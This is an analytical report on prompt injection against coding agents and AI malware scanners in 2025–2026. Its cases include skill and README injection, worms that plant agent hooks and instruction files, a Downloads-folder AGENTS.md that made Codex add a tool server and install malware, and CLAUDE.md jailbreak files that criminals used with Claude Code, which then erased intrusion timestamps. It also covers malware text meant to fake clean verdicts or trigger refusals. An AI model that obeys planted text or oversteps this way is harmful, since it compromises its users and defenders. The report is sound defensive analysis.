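### One attempt and many attempts

An attacker may need only one success, and can get more attempts by planting the same instruction in several places or waiting for many people to install a skill. If an instruction works in 20 per cent of single runs, the chance that it works at least once in five independent runs is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵).

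But an average success rate of 20 per cent over many instructions could also mean that one instruction in five always works and the other four never do. In that case, trying each instruction five times would not raise the rate.

The results from Schmotz and colleagues are between these extremes. The researchers placed each of 36 plainly harmful instructions at five positions in a skill file and counted how many worked at least once. GPT-5.2-Codex obeyed in 43 per cent of single runs, and 61 per cent of the instructions worked at least once in five attempts. If the attempts were independent, that figure would have been 94 per cent. For Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 16 to 19 per cent, compared with 58 per cent if the attempts were independent. The single and repeated tests used different sets of instructions and different judging models, so these comparisons are approximate, but they suggest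 that a model which resists an instruction once will usually resist it again.

This consistency can help attackers as well as defenders. An attacker can run the same agent privately, try many instructions and publish only one that works. The average over all the instructions would then understate the danger from the published one.

### How many published files carry risky instructions

These success rates apply only when an agent encounters a planted instruction, so the risk also depends on how common such instructions are. In their analysis of skill security, Li and colleagues cite *The Circus of Skills* (2026), in which the company Air Security surveyed 142,836 published skills. The survey found that 17,822 of them, about one in eight, took instructions from at least one outside source that users had no good reason to expect would stay the same. These skills had been installed 6.7 million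 times.

A skill that links to outside instructions can pass review and later become dangerous without any change to its own files. The survey measured this exposure and did not show that the 17,822 skills were malicious. Air Security also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells a firewall that checks skills for malicious instructions, according to Townsend (2026) in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*.

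Other surveys used narrower definitions and found smaller shares. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) estimates that about 910 skills, just under 2 per cent of those it examined, have risky installation commands in their main instruction file. Only about 40 have them in the installer script, where a conventional security review would probably look first. The harness runs neither file automatically, but the model reads the instruction file and may issue the commands itself.

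*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examined 29,257 skills that three scanners and a model acting as judge had all rated clean. Of these, 705 contained instructions for the agent to do something that many organisations forbid without supervision. One company had published 506 of them, all with the same installation line, and 134 other publishers accounted for the remaining 199. Many of these may be honest, since scanners are designed to detect malice and an organisation's rules may also forbid well-meant actions.

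*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) tested 633 real skills in several agents. In 25 per cent of 2,963 test runs, the skill used a route through which an attacker's text could have reached a sensitive operation. That figure again measures exposure, but small edits turned 15 of the skills into working attacks.

READMEs with hidden instructions seem to be much rarer. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined two million READMEs and found hidden text, including ordinary comments that a web page does not display, in 5.1 per cent of them. A model then flagged passages that could steer an agent, whatever the writer had intended, in 1,864 repositories, fewer than one in a thousand. The search covered only hidden text, so it would have missed a malicious step written in plain view, like those the 15 reviewers failed to notice.

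## 2026: planted instruction files in real attacks

By May 2026 criminals were distributing planted instruction files through public software registries. The TrapDoor campaign used malicious packages on npm (JavaScript), PyPI (Python) and Crates.io (Rust). These packages planted instruction files with hidden text, so that a coding agent could receive the attackers' instructions without the developer noticing. Pillar Security had demonstrated this kind of concealment 14 months earlier.

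The Hacker News (2026) dates the earliest activity to the evening of 22 May and counts more than 34 packages in over 384 versions, which a cluster of accounts published in waves. The attackers targeted developers who worked on cryptocurrency and AI, and their packages collected wallets, cloud credentials, browser data and keys for logging in to other machines. Several npm packages shared a component that also checked whether stolen Amazon and GitHub tokens still worked.

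As in the Nx attack, ordinary code collected the credentials without needing an agent, and the agent gave the attackers an additional opportunity. But the Nx malware prompted an agent only while it was running, whereas an instruction file can stay on the machine after the developer has removed the package. TrapDoor was a real attack, but it is unclear what the planted files added to it. The counts of packages and versions measure what the attackers published, not how many developers installed the packages or whether any agent obeyed the hidden text.

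CodingEagles, a software firm hit by a different campaign, reports in *Post-mortem* (2026) that a malicious npm package took over its coding agent through prompt injection, and that malicious code spread to at least eight projects. The firm attributes the package to PolinRider, a campaign linked to North Korea. CodingEagles is well placed to know which projects it had to clean, but it is harder to establish how the code got into them, because a malicious package that runs with a developer's permissions can alter other projects without an agent's help.

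Attackers have planted settings files too. Google Cloud describes one for the Cursor editor in a folder labelled as a coding challenge, which suggests that the attacker presented it as a test for job applicants. When someone opens the folder, Cursor reads the file, and the settings lead to code being downloaded from GitHub and run in memory. Antivirus engines on VirusTotal missed the file for several days. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses a language model to describe files, flagged it because of what the settings would do. A Mandiant analyst confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google connected it to an attacker it already tracked, but these findings don't show that anyone opened the folder.

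### Worms that restart with every session

Three days before TrapDoor appeared, a much larger attack hit npm using a worm, a program that spreads copies of itself. TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Hulud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 639 versions of 323 packages within one hour on 19 May. The group responsible, TeamPCP, steals developers' credentials and uses them to release altered versions of the packages they maintain. The altered packages then steal credentials from the people who install them.

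Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) explains how the Mini Shai-Hulud worm and a variant called Miasma use agents' configuration to survive and spread. npm packages can run a script during installation, and in an infected package that script starts the worm. The worm steals credentials and searches the developer's home folder for configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Codex and several other agents.

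The worm saves a copy of the malware elsewhere on the machine. Claude Code and Gemini CLI support hooks, so the worm adds one to their settings files that runs this copy at the start of every session. It leaves the developer's own hooks in place, and everything works as before. A developer who removes the infected package and replaces the stolen credentials could still lose the new ones the next time the agent starts.

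The worm adds text to the instruction files that Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot read. The text contains instructions for the model to run the malware in the background and not tell the user. For Cursor, the worm also creates a rule that applies to every conversation and every file in the project. A model might refuse to follow such text, as some did in the Nx attack, but a hook runs regardless of what the model does. Tenable does not report how often models complied.

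The worm also uses stolen GitHub tokens to add the altered configuration to other repositories the developer can change. A colleague who updates a shared project and starts an agent in it can then run the malware without having installed the infected package. A prompt asking whether to trust the folder may not help, because the colleague has probably trusted that project for months.

Tenable argues that agent configuration is more useful to an attacker than any other kind of file, because developers trust it, tools execute it automatically and models treat it as authoritative. The last two reasons apply to different files, since tools execute only settings and models follow only instructions. Tenable's claim that reviewers rarely check either kind as carefully as they check code is more convincing. A malicious hook also differs from a legitimate one only in the command it runs.

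The attackers also gave their server an address that imitated the one Claude Code uses to reach Anthropic, so the stolen data could pass for an agent's normal traffic. One malicious package contained text meant to make AI scanners refuse to analyse it.

TechRadar reported that OpenAI was among the companies that confirmed exposure in the wider campaign, and that the attackers used stolen credentials to create thousands of GitHub repositories. One of the affected packages normally gets about 10 million downloads a month, but TechRadar did not know how many people downloaded the malicious versions. It is also unclear how many victims the worm reached through an agent's configuration, because Tenable's evidence of what the worm does to the files it finds comes from the worm's code, not from a survey of infected machines.

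### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

*Markdown Is the New Executable* describes an attack that began with a single text file. Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents on its customers' computers, published the report on 22 October 2026, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). People write most instruction files in Markdown, a simple text format.

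Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* describes how Forever's software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing an npm package called function-color. The package belonged to a malicious campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. By the time of the report, the campaign was publicly known and npm had removed the package. Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, looked into why the agent had tried to install it. The instruction was in an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working, and not in the customer's code or any dependency.

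Nobody knew how the file had got there. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the researchers assume that a browser saved it from a website, probably one that the attackers had compromised. A web page can start a download without a click. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* explains that Chrome, Edge and Firefox by default save files to Downloads without asking where to put them. On the researchers' test page, the file arrived as the visitor left. The news site BleepingComputer tried a demonstration with a harmless file and received it. These tests show that a website can deliver an instruction file this way, but they don't confirm that this file came from one.

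The attack had one known target and caused no known damage. Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma ChatGPT Codex* reports that Forever blocked the package before it could run.

Weizman and Samet then gave the customer's file to Codex on an isolated virtual machine. Codex follows such a file only in folders it trusts, and it trusts Downloads if the user has worked there before. The researchers opened Codex in the folder and gave it an arbitrary task. In more than 90 per cent of attempts, Codex added a new tool server to its own settings and installed the package named in the file before starting on the task.

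In most of those attempts, the researchers replaced the malware with a harmless program that opened the calculator, and they ran the real package only once. The figure therefore shows how reliably Codex followed the instructions, but gives little information about the malware itself. It is higher than most rates in the controlled studies of 2026, but those studies averaged over many planted instructions. This figure comes from a single file, which its author had probably tried on Codex first.

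The file's style seems to have helped. It was 13 KB long and read like dull engineering guidelines. Codex refused a short request to install the package. Skynet's author had tried to override a model's instructions openly and failed, but this file presented the installation as a normal part of setting up a project.

The new server was in settings that apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session loaded it, in any project. Deleting the file from Downloads would not have removed the server. Researchers had demonstrated the same rewriting of configuration in 2025, but this time an attacker had written the file for real use.

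### A different attack on Claude Code

To test whether other agents had the same weakness, Weizman and Samet wrote a CLAUDE.md file. Help Net Security reports that they found Claude Code much harder to fool. In the attack that eventually worked, the file contained instructions to save a small settings change rather than install a package. The change would send Claude Code's traffic through a server described in the file as a company's internal gateway but controlled by the researchers.

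Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change, and often refuses one that looks wrong. In these tests it complied about half the time. Each request it then sent through the server contained the user's login token. The researchers copied a token, used it with Anthropic's service and took over the account without running any code on the victim's machine.

Whoever controls the server can also run code by posing as the model and sending tool calls, which the agent acts on. The redirection normally took effect the next time Claude Code started in that folder. But the file also contained instructions to start a helper agent, which connected through the attacker's server immediately. In about a fifth of tests, this let the researchers run code in the same session.

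News reports disagree about what happened in half of the tests. Help Net Security and Playtech say it was the settings change that exposed the token, while Mynavi News says code from the attacker's server ran. The difference matters to a victim because a stolen token endangers an account, while remote code endangers the whole computer.

The results for Codex and Claude Code aren't a fair comparison of the two products either, because the attacks required different actions and used different files. Codex received a file that a criminal had written for it, and Claude Code received one that two researchers had adapted. In both attacks, the agent changed its own settings because of a text file in the folder where it was working.

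Anthropic's fix for the similar redirection that Check Point reported in 2025 does not stop this attack, because the fix makes Claude Code wait until the user has trusted the folder, and the agent makes the change after that.

### Why file checks did not apply

Operating systems have long restricted programs downloaded from the internet. The browser marks a downloaded file, and when the user tries to open a marked program, the system requires confirmation or blocks it. The check happens when the program starts because the program can do nothing before then.

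The operating system treats an instruction file as a document, and the coding agent that opens it is a program the user has already installed and approved. When the agent installs a package, it uses npm, another approved program, which fetches the code directly from the registry rather than through the browser. The user therefore never sees a warning about a downloaded program. Antivirus software might still detect the package, but only if someone has already identified it as malicious, and function-color had gone unnoticed for about two years.

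The Downloads folder makes this worse because it is the one place where a website can put a file without the user's permission. Clubic reports that half of Forever's customers had started an agent in Downloads at least occasionally, and that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times on their machines. In about a quarter of all agent sessions, the agent opened a browser. An agent could therefore visit the malicious page itself, download the file and later follow its instructions without anyone watching. Forever sells monitoring for agents, so its customers may use agents more than most people do.

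Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch. The browser saves a file at a website's request, as browsers always have, the operating system stores a text document for the user, and the agent reads the instruction file in its folder. In their view, an agent that obeys such a file is working as designed, like a browser that displays a fraudulent page.

They are right that no single programming error causes the attack, but developers could still change the design. A harness could refuse to load instruction files from Downloads, or require a person's approval before an agent edits its own settings. Claude Code and Aider already required that approval in the tests by Li, Cui and colleagues. The comparison with browsers also supports changing the design, because browser makers added warnings about known fraudulent pages rather than leaving the problem to users. Clubic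 reports that, for now, OpenAI and Anthropic advise people to start agents in the relevant project's folder and never in Downloads.

### When the malicious commands are somewhere else

The file in Forever's case named a malicious package, so a careful reader or a scanner could have looked up the name. Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) showed how an attacker could avoid leaving even that clue. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) dates the demonstration, a proof of concept against Claude Code, to 25 June 2026. 0DIN reported no victims.

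Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes an attack that starts when a developer asks an agent to set up a project from GitHub. The README contains ordinary setup steps, one of which installs a Python package. The package fails when the agent first uses it, and the error message gives a command that will supposedly fix the problem. Agents see many such errors, and running the suggested command is usually the right response. In this attack, the command starts a script that looks up a text record in the domain name system, the internet's directory of website addresses, and runs whatever the record contains. In the demonstration, this opened a reverse shell, which gave the researchers control of the machine with the developer's permissions.

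The attacker's commands are stored outside the repository, in a record on the internet that the attacker can change at any time, so a victim could receive different commands after a reviewer has checked the project. The same problem affects the skills in Air Security's survey that take instructions from outside sources.

0DIN described the repository as free of malicious code, which is true in that a scanner would find no reverse shell in it. But the repository leads to a script that runs unknown text from the internet, and an experienced reviewer who followed every step would probably object to that. The agent judged each command as it came instead of following every step in advance, and no command looked alarming by itself. 0DIN therefore recommends that agents show what a command will execute as well as the command itself.

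A field experiment suggests that agents in real companies do install a stranger's code because of something they read, a question the demonstration leaves open. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a study of llms.txt files, which websites publish as guides for language models. The researchers found 8,265 of these files, and 120 of them, each on a different site, pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered.

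These were apparently honest mistakes by the sites' owners, but anyone could register a missing name and supply the code. The researchers registered a handful and published packages that did nothing except contact their server. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had contacted it. A few dozen more machines followed, some at other companies of that size and some at startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes.

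The companies suffered no harm, but unlike in a laboratory test, the machines' owners did not know about the experiment. A criminal who had registered the same names could have run malware on these machines. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many agents read the files and installed nothing.

### Attackers who configure their own agents

Criminals also run their own coding agents, but the model may refuse to help them. Some have used instruction files to make refusals less likely by misleading the model about what the work is for or who has permitted it. This is not prompt injection as defined earlier, because the person who writes the file is the agent's user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow.

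Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes an early example from criminal forums. It reports that jailbreaks pasted into a chat were becoming less useful. Forum members complained that the easy ones had disappeared and that AI companies kept closing accounts. Someone then distributed a ready-made jailbreak for Claude Code as a CLAUDE.md file, which redefined the agent's role and told it to set aside its safety rules. Screenshots showed what was supposedly remote-access malware that Claude Code had written as a result. They are weak evidence that the file worked, because screenshots on a criminal forum are partly advertising.

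A model cannot easily recognise such a file, because honest security researchers write similar ones. Check Point cites RAPTOR, a legitimate open-source project that uses skill files to turn Claude Code into a tool for finding and exploiting software flaws. An attacker can use the same instructions that a company uses to test its own systems.

Much stronger evidence comes from a series of break-ins at nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) attributes them to a single operator using Claude Code. Records recovered by researchers from the operator's servers show 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands executed by the agent over 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt. The operator also sent stolen data to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for analysis and used the results to assign further work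 to Claude.

Claude at first refused the requests, correctly recognising them as attacks. The operator then pasted into the project's instruction file a long set of notes on penetration testing, the practice of breaking into systems to find their weaknesses. Claude Code loaded the notes at the start of each later session, so the operator did not have to persuade the model again. After gaining full control of a civil registry server, the agent took further steps without being asked, such as extracting the file of encrypted passwords and cleaning up timestamps that could have revealed the intrusion.

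The order of events suggests that the file overcame the refusals, but the operator may also have worded the later requests differently. Manjusha and Emani's experiment with jailbreaks in skill files offers some support for the first explanation, but they tested open-weight models and gave the text a higher role label than Claude Code gives a project's instruction file.

The breach affected data including tax, vehicle and civil registry records and patients' files, and it also reached electoral systems. Check Point does not say how many people's records the operator took.

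In the same digest, Check Point describes Bissa Scanner, an operation with more than 900 confirmed compromises. Its operators used Claude Code to understand and repair their scanning software, and they did not need a special instruction file to do it. Nobody has documented a jailbreak. The repair requests probably looked harmless, even though the software was for attacking websites.

Cisco Talos found the same mixture of methods in attackers' own records. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had accidentally exposed these records online, including their prompts to Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, attackers usually just claimed to have permission and the model complied, and Talos saw no sophisticated tricks.

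Some attackers stored the claim that their targets were approved so that they would not have to repeat it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that a fraud operator instructed a model to treat every target as approved in advance, and that this instruction affected all later sessions. The article does not identify this operator's victims. Other attackers divided the work so that no single request looked like a crime. A toolkit called Hephaestus did this through its configuration, which included 15 written playbooks and more than a dozen agents in different roles. None of the agents had the whole plan. When one model refused outright, its operator switched to another with fewer restrictions.

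If an unsupported claim of permission is often enough to make a model comply, storing the claim in a file is mostly a convenience for the attacker. The file matters more with a model that sometimes refuses, because it puts the claim in the context before the first request of each session.

Researchers learned of these operators mainly because the operators were careless. Check Point notes that every operation in its March-April digest came to light through the attackers' mistakes or monitoring by AI companies, not through the victims' defences. Talos's records also came from accidental exposure. More careful attackers may be using the same methods without exposing their files, so these cases can't show how common the practice is.

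## 2026: malware that tries to stop or mislead AI analysis

Some attackers have added text to their malware to disrupt the AI models that defenders use to analyse it. The earliest examples, FRUITSHELL and Skynet, contained text meant to make the model report that the file was harmless. In 2026 attackers also tried to stop the model from producing a report, by imitating error messages, provoking refusals or giving the model more text than its context window could hold. Most of the evidence comes from the malware files, which show what the attackers attempted but not how defenders' models responded.

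### A false clean report

On 8 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of Python packages, many of them for biological research. StepSecurity (2026), a company that protects automated build systems, calls this the Hades campaign and attributes it to the attackers behind Miasma, the worm variant that altered agents' configuration. SecurityWeek reports that this wave affected at least 29 packages and that the affected npm and PyPI packages contained 471 malicious items in total.

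The malware started as soon as a program imported one of the packages. It downloaded Bun, ordinary software for running JavaScript, and used it to run a large script that began with a passage in plain English. According to StepSecurity, this passage contained instructions for any model reading the file to ignore the code that followed, classify the package as verified and report it as safe. The rest of the script was obfuscated and included 16 separately encrypted components.

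The encryption made the opening passage more useful to the attackers. A model that cannot decrypt the components has little other information about the file, so the false description may be the clearest account it has. But a package for biological research has no obvious need for 16 encrypted components, so a careful model could report them as suspicious without knowing what they contain.

The keys were also in the file, so StepSecurity could decrypt the components and see what they did. The malware read secrets from the memory of GitHub's build machines and altered the configuration of up to 14 AI tools. It therefore attacked both the agents developers use and the models that inspect packages. StepSecurity warns that a scanner could produce a false clean report if it does not strictly separate instructions from data, but doesn't name any scanner that has done so.

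### An analysis session that seems to be failing

A Mac program uploaded to VirusTotal on 22 May contained a more elaborate text. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by SentinelOne's research group SentinelLABS, reports that the program can steal browser data, command histories and the file in which macOS stores passwords, and that it lets its operator run commands through the messaging service Telegram. SentinelLABS has high confidence that the program belongs to a group of Mac malware aligned with North Korea.

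When a harness gives a model a suspicious file, it usually puts markers around the text to show where the file begins and ends. Gaslight exploits this with a 3.5 KB block that contains similar markers and 38 fake system messages. If the model mistakes one of the fake markers for the end of the file, it may treat the messages after it as the harness's own. SQL injection can start in a similar way, when a quotation mark in a user's input ends the data early.

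Some of the messages report that a login token has expired, that memory or disk space has run out, or that operations keep failing. Others falsely warn of security flaws, including injection vulnerabilities. SentinelLABS believes the author wanted the model to abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse it.

Skynet's author directly ordered the model to report the file as clean. Gaslight's messages instead describe a situation that would justify stopping. Real sessions sometimes run out of memory or disk space, and an agent should report such a problem instead of retrying forever. A model that has learned to reject orders from a file might therefore still act on an error notice.

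The attacker has to guess which format to imitate, because products can mark their data differently. A model might also notice that its tools still work despite 38 reports of trouble. SentinelLABS does not name any product that uses this format or report testing the messages on a model, so it is unclear whether the messages have ever stopped an analysis.

### A refusal instead of a report

The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 tried a much simpler text against a target in Ukraine. *GuardBreaker* (2026), by the security company ESET, describes a script that the group used early in the attack, written in the Windows scripting language VBScript. The script installs MATCHBOIL, which brings in further malware and is used only by this group. A comment in the script contained a request for help with building a nuclear weapon. ESET, which named the technique GuardBreaker, believes the group wanted an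 AI scanner to refuse the request before it reached the malicious code.

Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* reports that UAC-0099 typically targets the transport and energy sectors. The group has also passed targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

The comment suggests that UAC-0099 expected some defenders to use AI scanners. ESET notes that in other recent attacks the group checked for conventional analysis tools. But adding a comment takes little effort, so the group may have known nothing about this target's defences. Nobody has identified a scanner that the comment stopped.

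The Hades packages contained similar text. ESET reports that the security company Socket found invented system instructions and prohibited content before the JavaScript. The attackers were apparently content with either a refusal or a report that found no malware. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis warning that, in weak scanners, this header could cause a refusal, confuse the model or lead to a verdict before the scanner reaches the malware.

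The model may mistake the planted request for one from the analyst and decline it. The refusal can also come from a guardrail, a separate safety check on the text that enters or leaves the model. A guardrail can react to a forbidden subject even if the model correctly treats the whole file as data, so training the model to ignore planted instructions would not prevent a guardrail's refusal.

In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026), a researcher at the software security company JFrog, tested refusal text from a real attack. The text came from a file in the Shai-Hulud family of worms, which includes Miasma. The file began with text resembling classified documents about weapon systems, followed by obfuscated malware. Cohen gave the same file to several models through their chatbots, through APIs (the connections that other programs use), in Claude Code and on a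 local machine.

Guardrails blocked the response in every Claude test and when Cohen used Gemini through its API, but Gemini's chatbot found the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen also read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text. In the blocked tests, Cohen could see the model start to describe the suspicious code before the guardrail replaced the unfinished answer with a refusal.

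This is the best evidence that refusal text from real malware can work. It covers one file and the settings in use in June 2026, and Cohen expects the results to change as companies adjust their guardrails. Cohen tested general-purpose products, not commercial malware scanners, but a scanner built on one of the blocked services could have had the same problem. The two results for Gemini show that the model's name is not enough to predict the outcome.

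The top of the file is the safest place for an attacker to put the text, because an agent that reads the file in sections could then stop before it reaches any code. If a guardrail checks the whole input, the text can trigger it from any position. SentinelLABS also mentions a special string in leaked Shai-Hulud code that is meant to stop Claude Code from analysing the file. Such a string would probably affect only one company's models, whereas many companies' models refuse to help with weapons.

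### More text than the model can hold

One npm package was designed to use up the model's context window. According to ESET, the package's main file repeated a stock phrase of chatbot flattery tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. If the phrase takes five tokens, 40,000 repetitions would fill a window of 200,000 tokens, but only a fifth of a window of one million.

The result depends on what the harness does with a file that is too long. If it keeps only the beginning, the model receives thousands of compliments and no malicious code, and may report the file as odd but harmless. If it rejects the file, the analysis produces no verdict. If it splits the file into pieces, one of them will contain the malicious script, but the analysis will take longer and cost more.

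This attack does not depend on whether the model follows instructions, because any text of the same length would take up the same space. It resembles the older practice of padding malware to slow inspection. Identical repetitions are the easiest padding to remove, since ordinary software can replace them with a single copy. Varied text would be harder to remove without the risk of deleting real code.

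Socket found that the package also contained prompt injection, comments meant to trigger safety rules, and obfuscated code. Its author may have been experimenting or may not have known which method would work. ESET suggests other possible methods, such as oddly structured files that a scanner reads only in part, or malicious code disguised as confidential data that the model should not handle.

### Why a missing verdict can be enough

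When a model gives no verdict on a malicious file, whether the file gets through depends on the software around the model. Suppose a scanner calls a malicious file clean with probability c and gives no verdict with probability r, and the surrounding software lets through a share o of the files without a verdict. The malicious file then gets through with probability c + r·o.

Suppose refusal text leaves c at 2 per cent but raises r from 1 to 40 per cent. If the software fails open and lets through every file that gets no verdict, o is 1, and the malware's chance of getting through rises from 3 to 42 per cent. If it fails closed and lets none of those files through, o is 0, and the chance stays at 2 per cent. The same refusals could therefore seriously harm one company but only inconvenience another that uses the same model.

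Failing closed can also block harmless files, because the model may refuse to analyse them too. A security tool may contain real attack code, and laboratory software may mention dangerous chemicals. If a company checks 10,000 harmless files a day and the model refuses 1 per cent of them, 100 files will wait for a person or stay blocked. An attacker could make the queue longer by submitting more files with refusal text. ESET also warns that attackers could steer AI agents towards steps that need human review and take advantage of the delay.

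Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, argues that refusals can slow or halt an automated investigation and give an attacker time to finish. Cisco Talos (2026) reports that in July 2026 the main cloud model used by the AI platform Hugging Face refused to analyse forensic data during a breach, which delayed the response. Talos attributes the refusal to a guardrail that obstructed legitimate work, not to planted text.

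A false clean report still has an advantage for the attacker because it usually ends the investigation, whereas a refusal may lead an analyst to look at the file more closely.

### How often the text works

The October 2026 study by Fetterman at Cisco Talos covers 84 samples collected from January 2025 to July 2026. They belong to four confirmed families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. In test runs, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour about 35 per cent of the time.

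Fetterman found that attackers copied known techniques and developed more advanced ones. For example, the FRUITSHELL comment appeared in simple scripts and in a more sophisticated collection that Talos calls ROZESHELL.

The 35 per cent figure is a share of test runs, not of malware that got past a defender. It covers only the best techniques, so the average across all techniques must be lower. Readers also cannot use it to predict how a particular scanner will perform, because much depends on the instructions around the file, any guardrails and how the surrounding software handles a missing verdict.

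Even so, 35 per cent is a high success rate for a few lines of text. But malware in a public registry may have to get past several scanners, and one correct report can be enough to have the package removed. By contrast, someone who plants instructions for coding agents may need only one success in many attempts.

If each scanner had a 35 per cent chance of missing the malware and their errors were independent, using three scanners instead of one would cut the chance of missing it to about 4 per cent (0.35³ ≈ 0.04). The real figure could be much higher, because scanners that use the same model are likely to make the same mistake.

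### Whether readable text is always detectable

Fetterman argues that defenders can always detect such text because the model has to read it in plain language. That premise is largely right, because a model usually reads a suspicious file before anything has run, and text that is still encrypted then cannot influence the model.

Encoding is a partial exception, and Pillar Security's invisible characters are one example. Base64, a common way to write any data using 64 ordinary characters, would also hide text from a search for English phrases, and many models can decode it.

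An agent might decode the attacker's text as part of its normal work. Gaslight stores its data-stealing script in Base64, so anyone analyzing the script has to decode it. An attacker could put text for the model inside such a component, where a search of the original file would not find it. The defender would have to search everything that enters the context, including the output of the agent's tools.

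Encoded instructions are less reliable, however, as Embrace The Red's tests on Copilot showed. A scanner can also decode common formats before it searches.

Paraphrase is a greater problem for defenders, because the search that finds every copy of the FRUITSHELL comment would miss the same claim in different words. A second model could look for the meaning instead, but an attacker might mislead that model too.

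False descriptions are especially hard to filter. A comment that a script generates prime numbers is harmless if true, and a filter cannot check this without analysing the code, which is the scanner's task. Text meant to trigger a refusal is easier to recognise, because it works only if a model or guardrail identifies the subject as forbidden. If an attacker disguises the subject well enough to get past a filter, the text may also fail to trigger the refusal.

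Filtering is harder still because harmless files can also contain text written for a model, such as the prompts in applications built on language models and the instruction files in many projects. Suppose that one file in 1,000 contains evasion text, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of those files but also flags 1 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 files, it would flag 95 correctly and 999 wrongly, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be right. It would therefore be better to examine flagged files more closely than to block them automatically.

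Defenders can also miss text that they could detect. Gaslight's 38 messages were readable, but a month after the file was uploaded, the static engines on VirusTotal still did not flag it. Apple had added a detection rule by then, but the rule matched the file's exact hash, so a copy with one changed character would not have matched. The engines may not have been checking for text addressed to models. Talos found part of its collection by searching for such text, so the collection cannot show how much differently worded text those searches missed.

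An agent that can run programs may run malware as well as miss it. ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026) reports ESET's warning that attackers could hijack an agent's calls to outside tools to spread or run malware. The AI Now Institute (2026), a policy research organisation, demonstrated a similar danger with Claude Code and Codex. Its researchers altered a copy of an open-source library and asked each agent to test the library's security. The library's documentation recommended a security check that secretly started a malicious program, and both agents ran the check without asking the user. The agents were in modes that let a classifier approve commands instead of a person. The researchers also asked two of the underlying models whether the library contained prompt injection, and neither found any. The planted text looked like ordinary documentation, so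 a search for sentences addressed to AI tools would probably have missed it too.

### Text that must be read beside code that must not be

Most of the malware found in 2026 combined packing with text written for a model. Packing hides a program's code from any reader that does not unpack it, but the text has to reach the model, so the malware hid some parts of the attack and left others exposed.

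| Malware | What is hidden or absent | What is readable | How the readable text is meant to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hades packages | 16 encrypted components | A passage at the top of the script | The model reports the package as clean or refuses |
| Gaslight | The operator's settings, supplied only when it runs | 38 false system messages | The model believes that its session is failing |
| Cohen's Shai-Hulud sample | Obfuscated malware | Text about weapons | A guardrail blocks the answer |
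| GuardBreaker script | MATCHBOIL, which the script downloads | A request about nuclear weapons | The scanner refuses and stops |
| Padded npm package | Obfuscated code | A phrase repeated tens of thousands of times | The model runs out of room for the code |

The padded package fits the contrast least well. Its repeated phrase must enter the model's context, but the model does not have to interpret it. Like packing, the phrase can keep the code from reaching the model, but unlike packing, it does not hide the code from a conventional scanner that can process the whole file.

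The other texts don't prevent conventional detection either. According to the analysis Schneier quotes, a scanner can still match known patterns in Hades, measure how random its data looks, which often reveals encryption, and watch what the malware does. Cohen found several warning signs in the Shai-Hulud sample that can be detected without a model. The package was supposed to contain only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run anything, yet it started a script during installation. That script decoded and ran a large block of hidden code.

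If the attackers had encrypted the text about weapons together with the malware, the text would not have triggered the guardrail, and Claude could have finished describing the suspicious code.

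## 2025 and 2026: how the defences developed

Planted text does harm only if the harness loads it, the model follows it and the harness carries out the resulting action, so defenders can intervene at each of these points. In 2025 and 2026 AI companies made their models much better at resisting planted instructions, but persistent attackers could still succeed. Fixed limits in the harness are more dependable, though they block some of the work people want agents to do.

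### Before the harness loads a file

The simplest defence is for a person to read an instruction file before an agent does. Forever Security advises people to read any AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file they did not write, including those in a repository they have just copied, and to check the agent's settings for unfamiliar servers and web addresses, Help Net Security reports. For a team, this means reviewing changes to these files as strictly as changes to code. Review should catch blatant instructions, but it may miss a malicious step that looks like ordinary setup. In a study by Kao and colleagues, none of the 15 people who read altered READMEs found the planted step.

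GitHub warns reviewers when a file contains invisible Unicode characters, and a harness could delete them before the model receives the file. Deleting all of them would damage some legitimate text, since Persian and several Indian languages use invisible characters to control how letters join. Neither measure affects instructions written in visible text.

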